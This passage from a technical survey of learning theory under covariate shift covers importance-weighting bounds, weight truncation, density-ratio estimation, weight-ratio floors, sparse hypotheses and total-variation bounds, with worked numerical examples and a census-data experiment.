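R_Q(h) ≤ R̂_w(h) + 2^(5/4)·V·[(d·ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ))/n]^(3/8).

This bound requires many more examples because its exponent is 3/8 instead of 1/2. For rectangles (d = 4) with V² = 2, a gap of 0.1 at 99% confidence requires about 720,000 examples, compared with about 58,000 if the exponent were 1/2 and the constants were the same. Cortes and colleagues note that a more precise version of the bound converges faster but is harder to read.

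They also prove a lower bound. If H contains a hypothesis that is always wrong, B is finite and the variance of w is at least B²/n, then with probability at least 2/41² some hypothesis has a weighted error that differs from its deployment risk by at least

√((V² − 1)/(4n)).

So the dependence on V² is real, but the result is limited. The probability 2/41² is about 0.1%, so the result rules out better guarantees only at confidence levels above 99.9%. It also relies on a hypothesis that is always wrong, which a learner would be unlikely to choose. The weighted error of that hypothesis is the average weight, which normalizing the weights would set to exactly 1.

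### Why the confidence level becomes expensive

Suppose h errs only on the rare kind of input in the example with V² = 2, so its deployment risk is 0.1%. About 99% of samples of 10,000 training examples contain no such input, so their weighted error is 0. The other 1% nearly always contain exactly one, with a weight of 1,000, so their weighted error is 1,000/10,000 = 10%, a hundred times the true risk.

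If we know only the second moment, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that the error of the estimate is at most

√(V²/(δn))

with probability at least 1 − δ. This is 14% here for δ = 0.01. The dependence on δ is called polynomial. Bounded losses without a shift have the much better subgaussian dependence, in which ln(1/δ) replaces 1/δ. Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9999% multiplies a polynomial bound by 100 but a subgaussian one by only 1.7. The difference matters for learning, because a union bound over a million hypotheses needs a failure probability of δ divided by a million for each.

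Metelli, Russo and Restelli prove in *Subgaussian and Differentiable Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2021) that ordinary importance weighting cannot do better in general. For some P, Q and bounded function, the error is at least √((V² − 1)/(δn)) with probability at least δ, up to a factor close to 1 for small δ. The error can be this large because, as in the rare-input example, an input with training probability δ/n appears in a sample with probability about δ, and its weight can be as large as √(n(V² − 1)/δ) without pushing the second moment above V².

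This is consistent with the theorem with the exponent 3/8, whose bound depends on δ only through a logarithm. That theorem limits only how far the weighted error can fall below the true risk, and because losses are never negative, one huge weight can only push the estimate up. The theorem therefore still bounds the risk of the chosen hypothesis from above, but an inflated estimate may lead the learner to reject the best hypothesis in the class.

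### Shrinking and truncating the weights

To get subgaussian dependence in both directions, Metelli and colleagues replace each weight w by

w/(1 − η + ηw), with η = √(2·ln(1/δ)/(3V²n)).

This leaves weights near 1 almost unchanged and keeps all of them below 1/η. The estimate is no longer unbiased, but for losses up to 1 its bias is at most ηV², and its total error is at most

(2 + √3)·√(2V²·ln(1/δ)/(3n))

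with probability at least 1 − δ. In the rare-input example with δ = 0.01, the weight of 1,000 shrinks to about 75 and the bound is 9%. For δ = one in a million the bound is 16%, whereas Chebyshev's inequality gives 1,400%.

Choosing η requires knowing V². Metelli and colleagues also give a way to set η from the data, but its guarantee holds only if the third moment is finite and the sample is large enough.

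Their method also covers some cases in which the second moment is infinite, because it needs only a finite moment of some order above 1. The guarantee weakens as that order approaches 1. For two Gaussians with the same mean and a variance ratio r ≥ 2, the error in their theorem falls at a rate close to n^(−1/r). At r = 11, about the ratio in the failed simulation, halving the error would take roughly 2,000 times as much data.

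A simpler correction is truncation, which replaces every weight above a threshold τ with τ. Ma and colleagues use τ = √(nV²). At this threshold, a single example can contribute at most τ/n = √(V²/n) to the weighted error, and truncation lowers the expected weighted error by at most V²/τ, which also equals √(V²/n). For V² = 2 and n = 10,000, the threshold is about 141 and both bounds are about 1.4%.

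Their Theorem 4 applies the truncated weights to kernel ridge regression. The proof for the unweighted method compared the variation of the training and deployment inputs, and no such comparison seems to hold with V² in place of B. Weighting by w makes the two kinds of variation equal on average, and truncation controls the variance. With D nonzero eigenvalues, a suitable penalty gives

error_Q ≤ c·σ²·V²·D·(log n)³/n

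with high probability. This is the earlier rate with V² in place of B, apart from the logarithms. No method can do substantially better, because the shifts with a second moment of at most V² include all those with a density ratio of at most V². Ma and colleagues contrast it with the order √(V²D/n) that Cortes and colleagues' sharper theorem gives for such problems. The improvement is in the rate, though, since (log n)³ alone is about 780 at n = 10,000.

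This guarantee requires more information than the one for B-bounded shifts, because the learner has to know w at every training input as well as a cap on V². The theorem also assumes the uniformly bounded basis functions mentioned earlier and, in its simplest form, noise that is large compared with the function being learned.

Cortes and colleagues are less optimistic about truncation. In their simulation with a ratio of 0.75, capping weights made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of them, and then it increased the error. They argue that large weights are worth keeping if they are correct. The two results are compatible because Ma and colleagues' threshold, √(nV²), is very high. A training weight exceeds it with probability at most 1/n, so truncation affects at most one example in the sample on average. Cortes and colleagues had more success sorting the weights into quantiles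 and replacing each weight with the average of its quantile. When they chose the number of quantiles by cross-validation, this method converged faster than ordinary weighting.

### When the density ratio must be estimated

All of these results assume that we know w. Usually we have only inputs from P and Q, and must estimate it. One method trains a classifier to tell deployment inputs from training inputs. With equal numbers of each, if the classifier gives x a probability c(x) of coming from deployment, the estimate is ŵ(x) = c(x)/(1 − c(x)). Another chooses the function ŵ that minimizes

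½·E_P[ŵ(x)²] − E_Q[ŵ(x)],

with sample averages in place of the expectations. If the second moment of w is finite, this equals ½·E_P[(ŵ(x) − w(x))²] minus a constant, so the minimizer is the function closest to w, although w itself doesn't appear in the formula.

With estimated weights, the gap between the deployment risk and the weighted error has two parts:

R_Q(h) − R̂_ŵ(h) = E_P[(w − ŵ)·ℓ] + (E_P[ŵ·ℓ] − R̂_ŵ(h)).

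Adding labelled examples shrinks the second part but not the first, which is a bias. For losses between 0 and 1, this bias can be as large as E_P|w − ŵ|, so an average absolute error of 0.1 in the weights can make the estimated risk wrong by up to 10 percentage points.

*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* deals with ratios that have no cap. Its method first estimates the ratio of q to a mixture of p and q,

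φ(x) = w(x)/(a·w(x) + 1 − a),

which never exceeds 1/a. It then truncates the estimate and solves for w. The theory assumes that the moment of w of some order k above 2 is finite and that φ is smooth. A number s ≥ 1/2 measures the smoothness. With N unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the root-mean-square error of ŵ under P is at most a constant times

N^(−e), where e = (s/(2s + 1))·(1 − 4/k).

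The exponent e is positive only if k is above 4. The theorem allows moments of order k between 2 and 4, but its bound then grows with the sample size, so it gives no guarantee.

The constant is a problem too, because it includes the square root of the kth moment. In an example from the same paper, training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the deployment density is −ln x. The density ratio grows without limit near 0, but its kth moment is k!, so V² is only 2. The constant estimate ŵ = 1, which ignores the shift, has a root-mean-square error of exactly 1. In the least smooth case, s = 1/2, the theorem's bound does not fall below 1 until N exceeds about 10^17, whichever moment we use. The theorem therefore describes how the error eventually scales but doesn't certify an estimate from a realistic sample.

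If all moments are finite, the estimated weights give nearly the same rate for regression as the true ones, provided N is at least n^(1 + 1/(2s)). Ignoring constants, 10,000 labelled examples require a million unlabelled inputs from each distribution when s = 1 and 100 million when s = 1/2. The paper notes that unlabelled data, such as text from the web, are often cheap.

### Doubly robust estimation

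A second estimate can reduce the damage from errors in the weights. Kato and colleagues proposed such a method in 2023, and *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2026) gives guarantees for it at finite sample sizes. Alongside ŵ, the learner uses a preliminary regression function g that predicts y from x. It then chooses the function f that minimizes

(1/n)·Σ ŵ(x_i)·[(y_i − f(x_i))² − (g(x_i) − f(x_i))²] + (1/N)·Σ (g(x′_j) − f(x′_j))²,

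where the x′_j are N unlabelled deployment inputs. The last sum treats the predictions of g as labels for these inputs, and the weighted sum corrects for the mistakes in g.

If ŵ = w, the two terms that contain g cancel on average and leave the deployment risk of f, even if g is a poor predictor. If g is the true function f\*, the expected value of the square bracket is just the noise variance, which doesn't depend on f, so errors in ŵ don't affect the choice. In general, the bound on the mean squared error in deployment contains the product

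4·‖ŵ − w‖·‖g − f\*‖,

where both factors are root-mean-square errors under P. If each is 0.1, the product term is 0.04. If both fall at the slow rate n^(−1/4), it falls as n^(−1/2).

The remaining terms depend on the tails of the ratio. The theorem assumes that ŵ never exceeds a constant C, that the labels lie between −1 and 1, and that f\* belongs to the class the learner searches. It does not require w to be bounded, but since ŵ is bounded, ‖ŵ − w‖ is finite only if w has a finite second moment. C also multiplies the terms for sampling error. With C = 10, g between −1 and 1, and 99% confidence, getting one of these terms below 0.1 takes about 80 million labelled examples and as many unlabelled inputs. The theorem establishes that the two errors multiply, but its constants are too large to give a useful bound on most data sets.

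### A certificate during training

The guarantees so far hold for a sample size n fixed in advance. In practice, people watch the bound during training and stop when it looks good enough, which invalidates these guarantees. Enabe and Provasi derive a bound that holds simultaneously at all sample sizes above some minimum. They divide the sample sizes into blocks of geometrically growing length and split the allowed failure probability δ among them. This adds a factor of only about √(log log n).

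Their bound is of the PAC-Bayes type, in which the learner outputs a probability distribution ρ over hypotheses and pays for how far ρ departs from a prior distribution π chosen before seeing the data. The fixed-sample version states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected weighted loss of a hypothesis drawn from ρ is at most its weighted training error plus

√((KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2)/(2n − 1)),

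where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much ρ differs from π. The theorem requires ŵ·ℓ to lie between 0 and 1. If the weights can be as large as C, we must divide them by C first and multiply the result by C afterwards. With KL = 5, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the square root is 0.032, so for C = 10 the gap is 0.32. Enabe and Provasi penalize the second moment of ŵ when they train the network that estimates it, but the gap in their certificate depends on the largest weight.

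The ratio must be estimated from separate data, and the estimation error adds a bias of E_P|w − ŵ|. We have to add this bias to a bound on the weighted loss to get a bound on the deployment risk, but we can't compute it without knowing w. In experiments on synthetic and real data, Enabe and Provasi report lower deployment error than with unweighted training or older ratio estimators. They also report that the fixed-sample bound failed once, which they attribute to a change in the labels that the covariate shift assumption rules out.

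## A floor on the weight ratio of events

If a single input makes up 1% of deployment data and never occurs in training, the density ratio and its second moment have no finite bound. But a learner may still label this input correctly without having seen it. The shift harms the learner only if it errs on a region that is common in deployment but too rare in training to reveal the error. In 2012, Ben-David, Shalev-Shwartz and Urner therefore proposed comparing the probabilities that P and Q assign to whole regions.

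### Events instead of single inputs

Take a family of events, such as all intervals on a line or all boxes in a cube. The weight ratio over this family is the smallest value of

P(E)/Q(E)

among its events with Q(E) > 0. The ε-weight ratio r(ε) is the smallest value among those with Q(E) ≥ ε. If the family contains every event, the weight ratio is 1/B, where B is the smallest cap on the density ratio. For the photo classifier with B = 5, night photos have the lowest ratio, 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Choosing a smaller family or a larger ε can only raise the ratio.

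Urner (2013), in *Learning with non-Standard Supervision*, gives two reasons for placing the floor on events rather than single inputs. A floor on the ratio at every word is unrealistic for a tagger trained on news and used on legal documents, because some technical terms in those documents will never appear in a news article. It is also impossible to verify such a floor from finite samples.

Ignoring small events helps with the first problem. Suppose 1% of deployment inputs are of a new kind and the rest follow P. The new inputs have probability 0 under P, so r(0.01) is 0. But if an event has deployment probability 2%, at least half of that probability comes from ordinary inputs, so r(0.02) is about 0.5, and r(0.05) is about 0.81.

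Restricting the family of events has a similar effect. In the earlier example with 1,000 points, where P is uniform over the odd points and Q over the even ones, the ratio at every deployment point is 0. An interval with at least 1% deployment probability contains at least five even points and so at least four odd ones, which makes r(0.01) over intervals 0.8. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) contrasts this approach with moments of the density ratio. Both relax the pointwise ratio, the first by comparing P and Q on larger sets and the second by using a lower-order moment.

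We can estimate the ε-weight ratio from unlabelled inputs if the family has a finite VC dimension. Urner proves that

(16/α²)·(d·ln(16d/α²) + ln(8/δ))

inputs from each distribution suffice, where d is the VC dimension and α is the largest error we tolerate in the estimated probability of any event. For rectangles in the plane (d = 4), with α = 0.01 and 99% confidence, this is about 9.6 million inputs from each. If the true ratio is 0.5 for rectangles with deployment probability of at least 9%, the estimate then certifies a ratio of at least 0.23 for those with at least 11%. The gap comes from the errors of up to 0.01 in both probabilities, which matter more for smaller events.

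### Nearest neighbours and boxes

The nearest-neighbour rule gives each deployment input the label of the closest training example. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) presents a guarantee for this rule for inputs in the d-dimensional unit cube. The guarantee requires covariate shift and a weight ratio of at least r over axis-aligned boxes.

These two conditions are not enough, because labels could still alternate between neighbouring points, as they could in the example with odd and even points. The theorem therefore also limits how quickly labels change. Let l(x) be the probability that input x has label 1. For a slope L, let φ(L) be the probability that a deployment input x has some other input x′ for which

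|l(x) − l(x′)| > L·‖x − x′‖.

If every input has a fixed label, φ(L) is the share of deployment inputs within a distance of 1/L of an input with the opposite label. It is small when the boundary between the classes runs through sparsely populated regions. For every L, the expected deployment risk after m training examples is at most

2R\* + φ(L) + 4L√d / (r·m^(1/(d+1))),

where R\* is the lowest deployment risk that any rule can achieve.

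The proof divides the cube into boxes of side s. If the box around a deployment input contains a training example, the nearest neighbour is at most s√d away, so the neighbour's label probability is close to the input's unless the input is one of the exceptions counted by φ. The factor 2 in front of R\* comes from the rule copying a random label. Two inputs with the same l have different labels with probability 2l(1 − l), which is at most twice the unavoidable error.

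The remaining inputs are in boxes that the training sample missed. A box b has training probability P(b) and goes unseen with probability (1 − P(b))^m. Since u(1 − u)^m never exceeds 1/(em), the missed boxes have an expected total training probability of at most 1/(em·s^d), there being 1/s^d boxes. Their deployment probability can be larger by a factor of at most 1/r. The expected distance to the nearest neighbour is therefore at most

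√d·(1/(e·r·m·s^d) + s),

and a suitable choice of s gives the theorem.

To keep the bound constant as r falls, the theorem requires m to grow by a factor of (1/r)^(d+1), which is 2,048 when r = 1/2 and d = 10. The box argument requires only a factor of 1/r. In the expression above, r appears only as a multiplier of m, so choosing s = (rm)^(−1/(d+1)) gives a bound proportional to (rm)^(−1/(d+1)), and doubling m compensates for r = 1/2. The published exponent comes from the last step of Urner's proof, which multiplies both terms by 1/r and then chooses s without regard to r.

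For fixed labels, Urner's own theorem has the milder dependence on r. If d = 2 and at most 5% of deployment inputs lie within 0.1 of an input with the opposite label, about 14,700/r examples suffice for 10% error with 90% confidence, or 29,400 at r = 1/2. Increasing the dimension raises this number far more than the shift does. With d = 10 and everything else the same, the formula gives about 7 × 10^16 examples even when r = 1.

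### When the predictor must come from a fixed class

The nearest-neighbour rule can output any labelling. We may need a predictor from a particular class, for example because it has to be fast or easy to interpret. Training data alone can then be useless for choosing one, even when the weight ratio is high.

In one example, the points −1, 0 and 1 have labels 1, 0 and 1. The class H consists of the two constant rules and the half-spaces on the line, which give one label to everything left of a cut and the other label to everything right of it. No rule in H fits all three points. P gives each point probability 1/3. Q gives probability 1/2 to 0 and 1/2 to one of the outer points, so the ratio P/Q is never below 2/3.

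If the outer deployment point is −1, the rule "1 on the left, 0 on the right" with a cut at −0.5 makes no errors. If the outer point is 1, the mirror image of this rule makes no errors. Each rule is wrong on half of the deployment inputs when the other outer point occurs, and every other rule in H is wrong on at least half whichever point occurs. A learner can determine all three labels from an infinite training sample, but not which outer point will occur, so no learner that uses only training data can guarantee a deployment error below 1/2.

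A few unlabelled deployment inputs solve the problem. In a sample of seven, at least one falls on an outer point with probability 127/128, which reveals which outer point matters. Ben-David describes the general method, which is to label a sample of deployment inputs with a rule such as nearest neighbour and then fit a hypothesis from H to those labels. Any accurate predictor can do the labelling, because the fitting step produces the simple one.

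### A lower bound that grows with the domain

Ben-David and Urner prove that the unlabelled sample sometimes has to be enormous, even in a setting that looks very easy. The inputs come from a finite set X, the labelling rule does not change, and the ratio P/Q is at least 1/2 at every input. The learner also knows that all deployment inputs have the same label and only has to find out whether it is 0 or 1, which a single labelled deployment example would reveal.

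In the hard case, P is uniform over X and Q is uniform over a half of X that the learner doesn't know. All inputs in that half have one label, and all others have the opposite label. The learner receives m labelled training examples, about half of them with each label, and N unlabelled deployment inputs. To learn which label the unknown half has, it needs an input that appears in both samples.

Such coincidences follow the arithmetic of the birthday paradox, in which 23 people suffice for an even chance of a shared birthday although the year has 365 days. Urner shows that no learner can reach error ε with probability 1 − δ, for any ε + δ ≤ 1/4, if

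m + N < √(ln 2 · |X|) − 1.

For a million possible inputs, the bound is about 830 examples, and for a trillion, about 830,000. Ben-David states the same result with slightly different constants. There are 2^784 black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels, so if P were uniform over them, the bound would be about 10^118 examples. Real images occupy a tiny part of that set, but the example shows that neither the VC dimension nor the density ratio controls the number of examples.

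This does not contradict the guarantee for B-bounded shifts, which assumes that some hypothesis makes no errors in training. Here each constant rule is wrong on half of the training inputs, so the class fits only the deployment labels. If the assumption held, a class of two hypotheses with B = 2 would need only about 60 examples for 10% error with 90% confidence.

The result also shows how strong an assumption the theorems on importance weighting make when they treat the density ratio as known. Here the learner's only difficulty is finding that ratio, which is 2 on the hidden half and 0 elsewhere. If it knew the ratio, it could determine the answer from any training example with nonzero weight. Urner extends the bound to the unit cube by placing the points on a grid. With ten points along each of ten dimensions, the learner needs at least 83,000 examples, even though the labels are Lipschitz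 with constant 9.

Most of these examples can be unlabelled. Urner analyses a learner that divides the cube into boxes, discards every training example whose box contains no deployment input, and then minimizes training error over H. If labels never change within a distance γ, and some rule in H fits the deployment labels with the same margin, the number of labelled examples needed depends only on the VC dimension, the accuracy required and a weight ratio. The unlabelled sample must include an input from every box that matters, which takes about 34,800 inputs for d = 2, γ = 0.1 and ε = δ = 0.1.

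Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, object that worst-case results give too much weight to situations that are hard but rare. They assume that nature draws P, Q and the labelling rule from a known distribution and ask for the lowest average risk. The best learner then predicts whichever label is most probable given the data. When the labels are binary, they prove that its risk is at least

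U²/4 + e²,

where U is the average remaining uncertainty about a deployment label, in bits, and e is the risk of the best possible learner. In the hidden-half example, with both labellings equally likely and no coincidence yet, U is about 1 and e about 1/2, so the bound is about 1/2. Averaging therefore gives a better result only if we have reason to think that such situations are unusual.

### A guarantee for any hypothesis class

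The lower bound disappears if the hypothesis class contains the true rule for training inputs as well. Aaronson and colleagues prove that, in this realizable case, any hypothesis that agrees with all the training data has deployment error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, provided

m ≥ c·(d / (ε·r(ε)))·log(1/(δ·ε·r(ε))),

where d is now the VC dimension, c is a constant and r(ε) covers all events.

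This guarantee has the same form and proof as the one for B-bounded shifts, with 1/r(ε) in place of B. It improves on that guarantee because r(ε) can be positive even when no finite B exists. For example, suppose the training inputs are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the deployment inputs have the same distribution but with mean 1. The worst event with deployment probability ε is then the upper tail. For a class of a million hypotheses and δ = 0.01, the finite-class formula gives the following sample sizes.

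| Target error ε | r(ε) | Examples without a shift | Examples with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 184 | about 1,640 |
| 1% | 0.044 | 1,842 | about 42,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.022 | 18,420 | about 850,000 |

Each tenfold reduction in error costs more than a tenfold increase in data, because r(ε) falls along with ε.

The proof uses the ratio only on regions where two hypotheses disagree, so we could restrict the family of events to those regions. This raises r(ε). It also makes the ratio possible to estimate for many hypothesis classes, whereas the ratio can't be estimated for the family of all events.

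### Sparse hypotheses

Aaronson and colleagues concede that their theorem doesn't cover most of the shifts people care about, because deployment inputs often include kinds that never occurred in training. If these make up a fraction ε or more of deployment inputs, r(ε) is 0. To address this, they look at only some of each input's features.

A hypothesis is k-sparse if it depends on at most k of the n features. Let f be the true rule, h the learned one, and A the set of features that either of them uses, which contains at most 2k features. Whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on its features in A. So if P and Q give the same distribution to those features, h has the same error in training and deployment, and the remaining features may change in any way at all. If the two distributions only overlap on A, with r(ε) ≥ r there, then

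m ≥ c·((d + k·log n) / (rε))·log(1/(δrε))

examples suffice, where d is the VC dimension of the rules that use a given set of k features.

The term k·log n accounts for the search over sets of features, and it is small. If there are a million features and each rule is a half-space in five of them, Aaronson and colleagues' lemma shows that the whole class has a VC dimension of at most about 715, compared with 1,000,001 for half-spaces in all million features.

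The set A must include the features of h, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the rule "animal XOR pixel colour" in the red-pixel example. A limit on k can exclude such rules. In Goodman's puzzle, for example, if a gem's features are its kind and the date, "emeralds are green" uses one feature and "emeralds are grue" uses two, so a learner restricted to 1-sparse rules cannot choose grue. This solution depends on the choice of features.

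### Subspaces instead of features

Rotating the coordinates can turn a rule that uses one feature into one that uses all of them. Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to subspace juntas, rules of the form f(x) = g(Wx), where W is a matrix that reduces the n features to k linear combinations. P and Q then need to overlap only on the subspace spanned by the rows of the true and learned matrices. This removes the dependence on a choice of axes, but it doesn't answer Goodman completely, since translating between "green" and "grue" is not a linear change of coordinates.

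The class of subspace juntas can also be too flexible to learn, even if g is one fixed function. Let g(z) be 1 when the whole-number part of z is odd and 0 otherwise, and let f(x) = g(w·x) for a vector w of length 1. Suppose the data points lie at distances 2, 4, 8 and so on from the origin along the first axis. For the i-th point, w·x is 2^i times the first coordinate of w. If that coordinate is 0.y₁y₂y₃… in binary, multiplying it by 2^i moves the digit y_i to just before the binary point, so f gives the i-th point the label y_i. Some choice of w therefore produces any given labelling of any number of these points, so the VC dimension is infinite.

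Simpler choices of g avoid this. If g combines t polynomial inequalities of degree at most ℓ by a fixed logical formula, the VC dimension is at most

2·(kn + t·(k+ℓ choose ℓ))·log₂(12t(ℓ + 1)).

Many neural-network classifiers have this form. For n = 1,000, k = 5, t = 10 and ℓ = 2, the cap is about 88,500, while searching for five individual features among 1,000 adds only about 345 to the VC dimension. Allowing arbitrary directions makes the cap much larger because the matrix W has kn entries to learn.

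### When no hypothesis is perfect

In the agnostic case, let opt be the lowest training risk in the class, and let f\* be a hypothesis that achieves the joint error λ. If r(ε) ≥ r on the features that h and f\* use, Aaronson and colleagues prove that a hypothesis h with the lowest error on the training sample satisfies

R_Q(h) ≤ (opt + λ)/r + ε.

The required sample is of order (d + k·log n + log(1/δ))/(r²ε²), so r = 0.1 multiplies it by 100.

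The proof compares h with f\*. On a training input where they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree with probability at most opt + R_P(f\*), plus a small sampling error. In deployment, this probability is at most 1/r times as large. Adding the deployment risk of f\* gives the bound.

With opt = λ = 0.02 and r = 0.1, the guarantee is 40% plus ε. At r = 0.04 the guarantee is vacuous, and a larger sample reduces only ε. The factor-B argument gives about 20% for a hypothesis with the same training risk and B = 10, but it assumes the labelling rule stays the same, whereas the bound with λ also covers changes in the labels.

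### An experiment with census data

Aaronson and colleagues illustrate the role of sparsity with the 2024 American Community Survey, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They take 81,451 people from California, hold out a fifth for validation, and train on the rest. They then test on 58,797 people from Texas. Each person has 711 columns of data, 287 of which belong to the standard feature set for this task. The model is logistic regression with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, over five random splits.

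| Columns the model uses | California, held out | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy in Texas peaks at about 102 columns and then falls by more than nine points. Accuracy in California hardly changes, so validating on Californian data would not reveal the decline. At around 100 columns, the model also begins to use features whose distributions differ more between the two states.

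Weakening the penalty in the last step of the experiment lowers the accuracy in Texas from 79.0% to 77.3% but adds only about one column on average, from 700.6 to 701.8, so the number of columns cannot be the whole explanation. A weaker penalty also permits larger coefficients, which probably cause some of the loss in accuracy.

The agnostic bound is also loose here. If no sparse linear rule does much better than the one with 102 columns, opt is about 12% and λ is about 26%. The bound is then about 38% even with r = 1, but the error in Texas is 13%.

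### What the user cannot see

Aaronson and colleagues measured the shift in one column at a time, and they acknowledge that this doesn't verify the condition of their theorems, which concerns the joint distribution of all the features in A. For example, two yes-or-no features might each be "yes" half the time in both states, yet always agree in one state and always disagree in the other. Each column would show no shift, but the joint distributions wouldn't overlap.

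A user can inspect the learned rule h, list its features and test for overlap on them, but cannot list the features of the true rule f. Suppose f is x₁ XOR x₂ and x₂ is always 0 in training. The learner returns h = x₁, which fits the training data perfectly. In deployment, x₁ has the same distribution but x₂ is always 1. Every overlap test on the features of h succeeds, yet h is wrong on every deployment input. The user's data would look the same if f were x₁, in which case the change in x₂ would be harmless.

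To be safe, a user who does not know f would need overlap on every set of features that f might use, combined with those h uses. With 711 columns there are about 1.5 trillion sets of five, and if one column has no overlap, neither does any set that contains it. The user would then need to know from some other source that this column has no effect on the label. The theorem explains why a sparse rule may still work after a large shift, but the user needs that kind of subject knowledge to apply the guarantee to a particular deployment.

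### Ratios that shrink with the region

Learning can still be possible when the weight ratio over all events is zero. Suppose deployment inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the training density is 2x, so that inputs near 0 are rare in training. The interval from 0 to ε has probability ε² in training and ε in deployment, so r(ε) = ε. The density ratio is unbounded and its second moment is infinite, but Aaronson and colleagues' first theorem still applies and requires a sample of order d/ε², up to a logarithmic factor.

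Hanneke and Kpotufe, in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, describe such shifts by an exponent. The excess risk of h is the amount by which its risk exceeds the lowest in the class. The transfer exponent is the smallest ρ for which some constant C satisfies

C·(excess training risk of h) ≥ (excess deployment risk of h)^ρ

for every h in the class. If the true rule in the example is a threshold at 0, a learned threshold at t has excess risk t² in training and t in deployment, so ρ = 2. In the absence of noise, a weight ratio bounded above zero on the regions where h and the best rule disagree gives ρ = 1.

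The exponent depends on the class, so it can be finite even when P and Q share no inputs. Hanneke and Kpotufe give the example of inputs spread evenly over a small sphere in training and a larger one in deployment. A flat boundary through the common centre divides both spheres in the same proportions, so ρ = 1 and C = 1 for rules with such boundaries.

Suppose the hypothesis that is best in training is also best in deployment. With m training examples, the best possible guarantee on excess deployment risk is then, up to constants and logarithms,

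(d/m)^(1/((2 − β)ρ)),

where β lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the training labels are less noisy. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove a matching lower bound for ρ ≥ 1. With β = 0, the rate is (d/m)^(1/(2ρ)). The table takes d = 10 and m = 100,000, so d/m = 0.0001, and ignores constants.

| ρ | Excess deployment risk | Labelled deployment examples that do as well | Increase in data that halves the risk |
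|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 4-fold |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 16-fold |
| 4 | 0.32 | 100 | 256-fold |

A smaller weight ratio multiplies the required sample size by a constant, but a larger ρ makes the error fall more slowly as training examples are added. At ρ = 4, a hundred labelled deployment examples help as much as the whole training set. Hanneke and Kpotufe show that a learner with both kinds of data can do no better, up to constants, than one that uses only the more informative kind. The exponent ρ can also be below 1. If training inputs cluster around the true boundary, a learner can locate it with fewer examples than it would need from deployment.

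When there is no fixed hypothesis class, the floor can apply to small balls instead of the regions where hypotheses disagree. In *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (2018), Kpotufe and Martinet require that every ball of radius t around a deployment input satisfy P(ball) ≥ c·t^γ·Q(ball). The balls with the lowest training probability P relative to deployment probability Q determine the exponent γ. In the example with training density 2x, these balls are centered at 0 and γ = 1.

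Pathak, Ma and Wainwright (2022), in *A New Similarity Measure for Covariate Shift with Applications to Nonparametric Regression*, average over deployment inputs instead. Their measure is

S(t) = E_Q[1/P(ball of radius t around x)].

This average affects the error when we estimate a function at x by averaging the training labels within a distance t. About m·P(ball) examples contribute, so noise of variance σ² adds roughly σ²/(m·P(ball)) to the squared error at x, and σ²·S(t)/m on average over deployment. If the function's slope is at most 1, averaging over nearby points adds at most t². When S(t) grows like t^(−a) as t shrinks, the best choice of t gives a squared error of order m^(−2/(2+a)).

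For uniform inputs on a line and no shift, a = 1 and the error is about m^(−2/3). With training density 2x, S(t) increases only by a factor of order ln(1/t), so the error is the same up to a logarithmic factor. An analysis that applies the worst ball's ratio everywhere gives a = 2 and an error of m^(−1/2). With a million training examples, the first rate gives an error of 0.0001 and the second gives 0.001. Reaching 0.0001 at the second rate would take a hundred million examples.

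## A cap on total variation or discrepancy

The simplest additive limit is a cap on the total variation distance,

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|,

which is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they have no inputs in common.

### The total variation bound

Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1 and covariate shift holds, so the expected loss ℓ(x) of a hypothesis h at the input x is the same in training and deployment. Let A be the set of inputs with q(x) > p(x). Then

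R_Q(h) − R_P(h) = Σ (q(x) − p(x))·ℓ(x)

≤ Σ over A of (q(x) − p(x)) = Q(A) − P(A) ≤ TV(P, Q).

The first inequality drops the negative terms and replaces ℓ(x) with 1 in the others. The deployment risk is therefore at most the training risk plus the total variation distance. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) states the bound with the L1 distance, the sum of |q(x) − p(x)| over all inputs. The L1 distance is twice the total variation distance, so that bound is looser than necessary.

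In the photo example, where B = 5, the share of night photos rises from 10% to 50%, so the distance is 0.4. For a classifier with 1% training error, the additive bound is 41% and the factor-B bound is 5%. At 10% training error, both bounds are 50%, which is the deployment error of a classifier that gets every night photo wrong and every day photo right. Above 10%, the additive bound is smaller.

Since more training data cannot reduce the distance, guaranteeing a deployment error of ε in the realizable case requires a training error below ε − TV. A finite class therefore needs

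m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (ε − TV)

examples. With a million hypotheses, δ = 0.01 and a distance of 0.3, this is 1,842 examples for a deployment error of 31% and about 18,420 for 30.1%. No sample size guarantees 30% or less. This is a real limit, because 30% of deployment inputs may be of a kind that never occurs in training, and a hypothesis that fits every training example may be wrong on all of them.

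In the agnostic case the loss can be twice as large. Tian shows that the learner's deployment risk exceeds the lowest in the class by at most 2·TV plus sampling error. Suppose 70% of inputs follow the same distribution in training and deployment, and the other 30% are of kind U in training and kind V in deployment. Hypothesis h₁ is wrong only on U. Hypothesis h₂ is wrong on V and on a region of the shared inputs that has probability 29%. The training errors are 30% and 29%, so a learner with enough data chooses h₂, which has a deployment error of 59%, even though h₁ has a deployment error of zero.

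### Restricting the events to the hypothesis class

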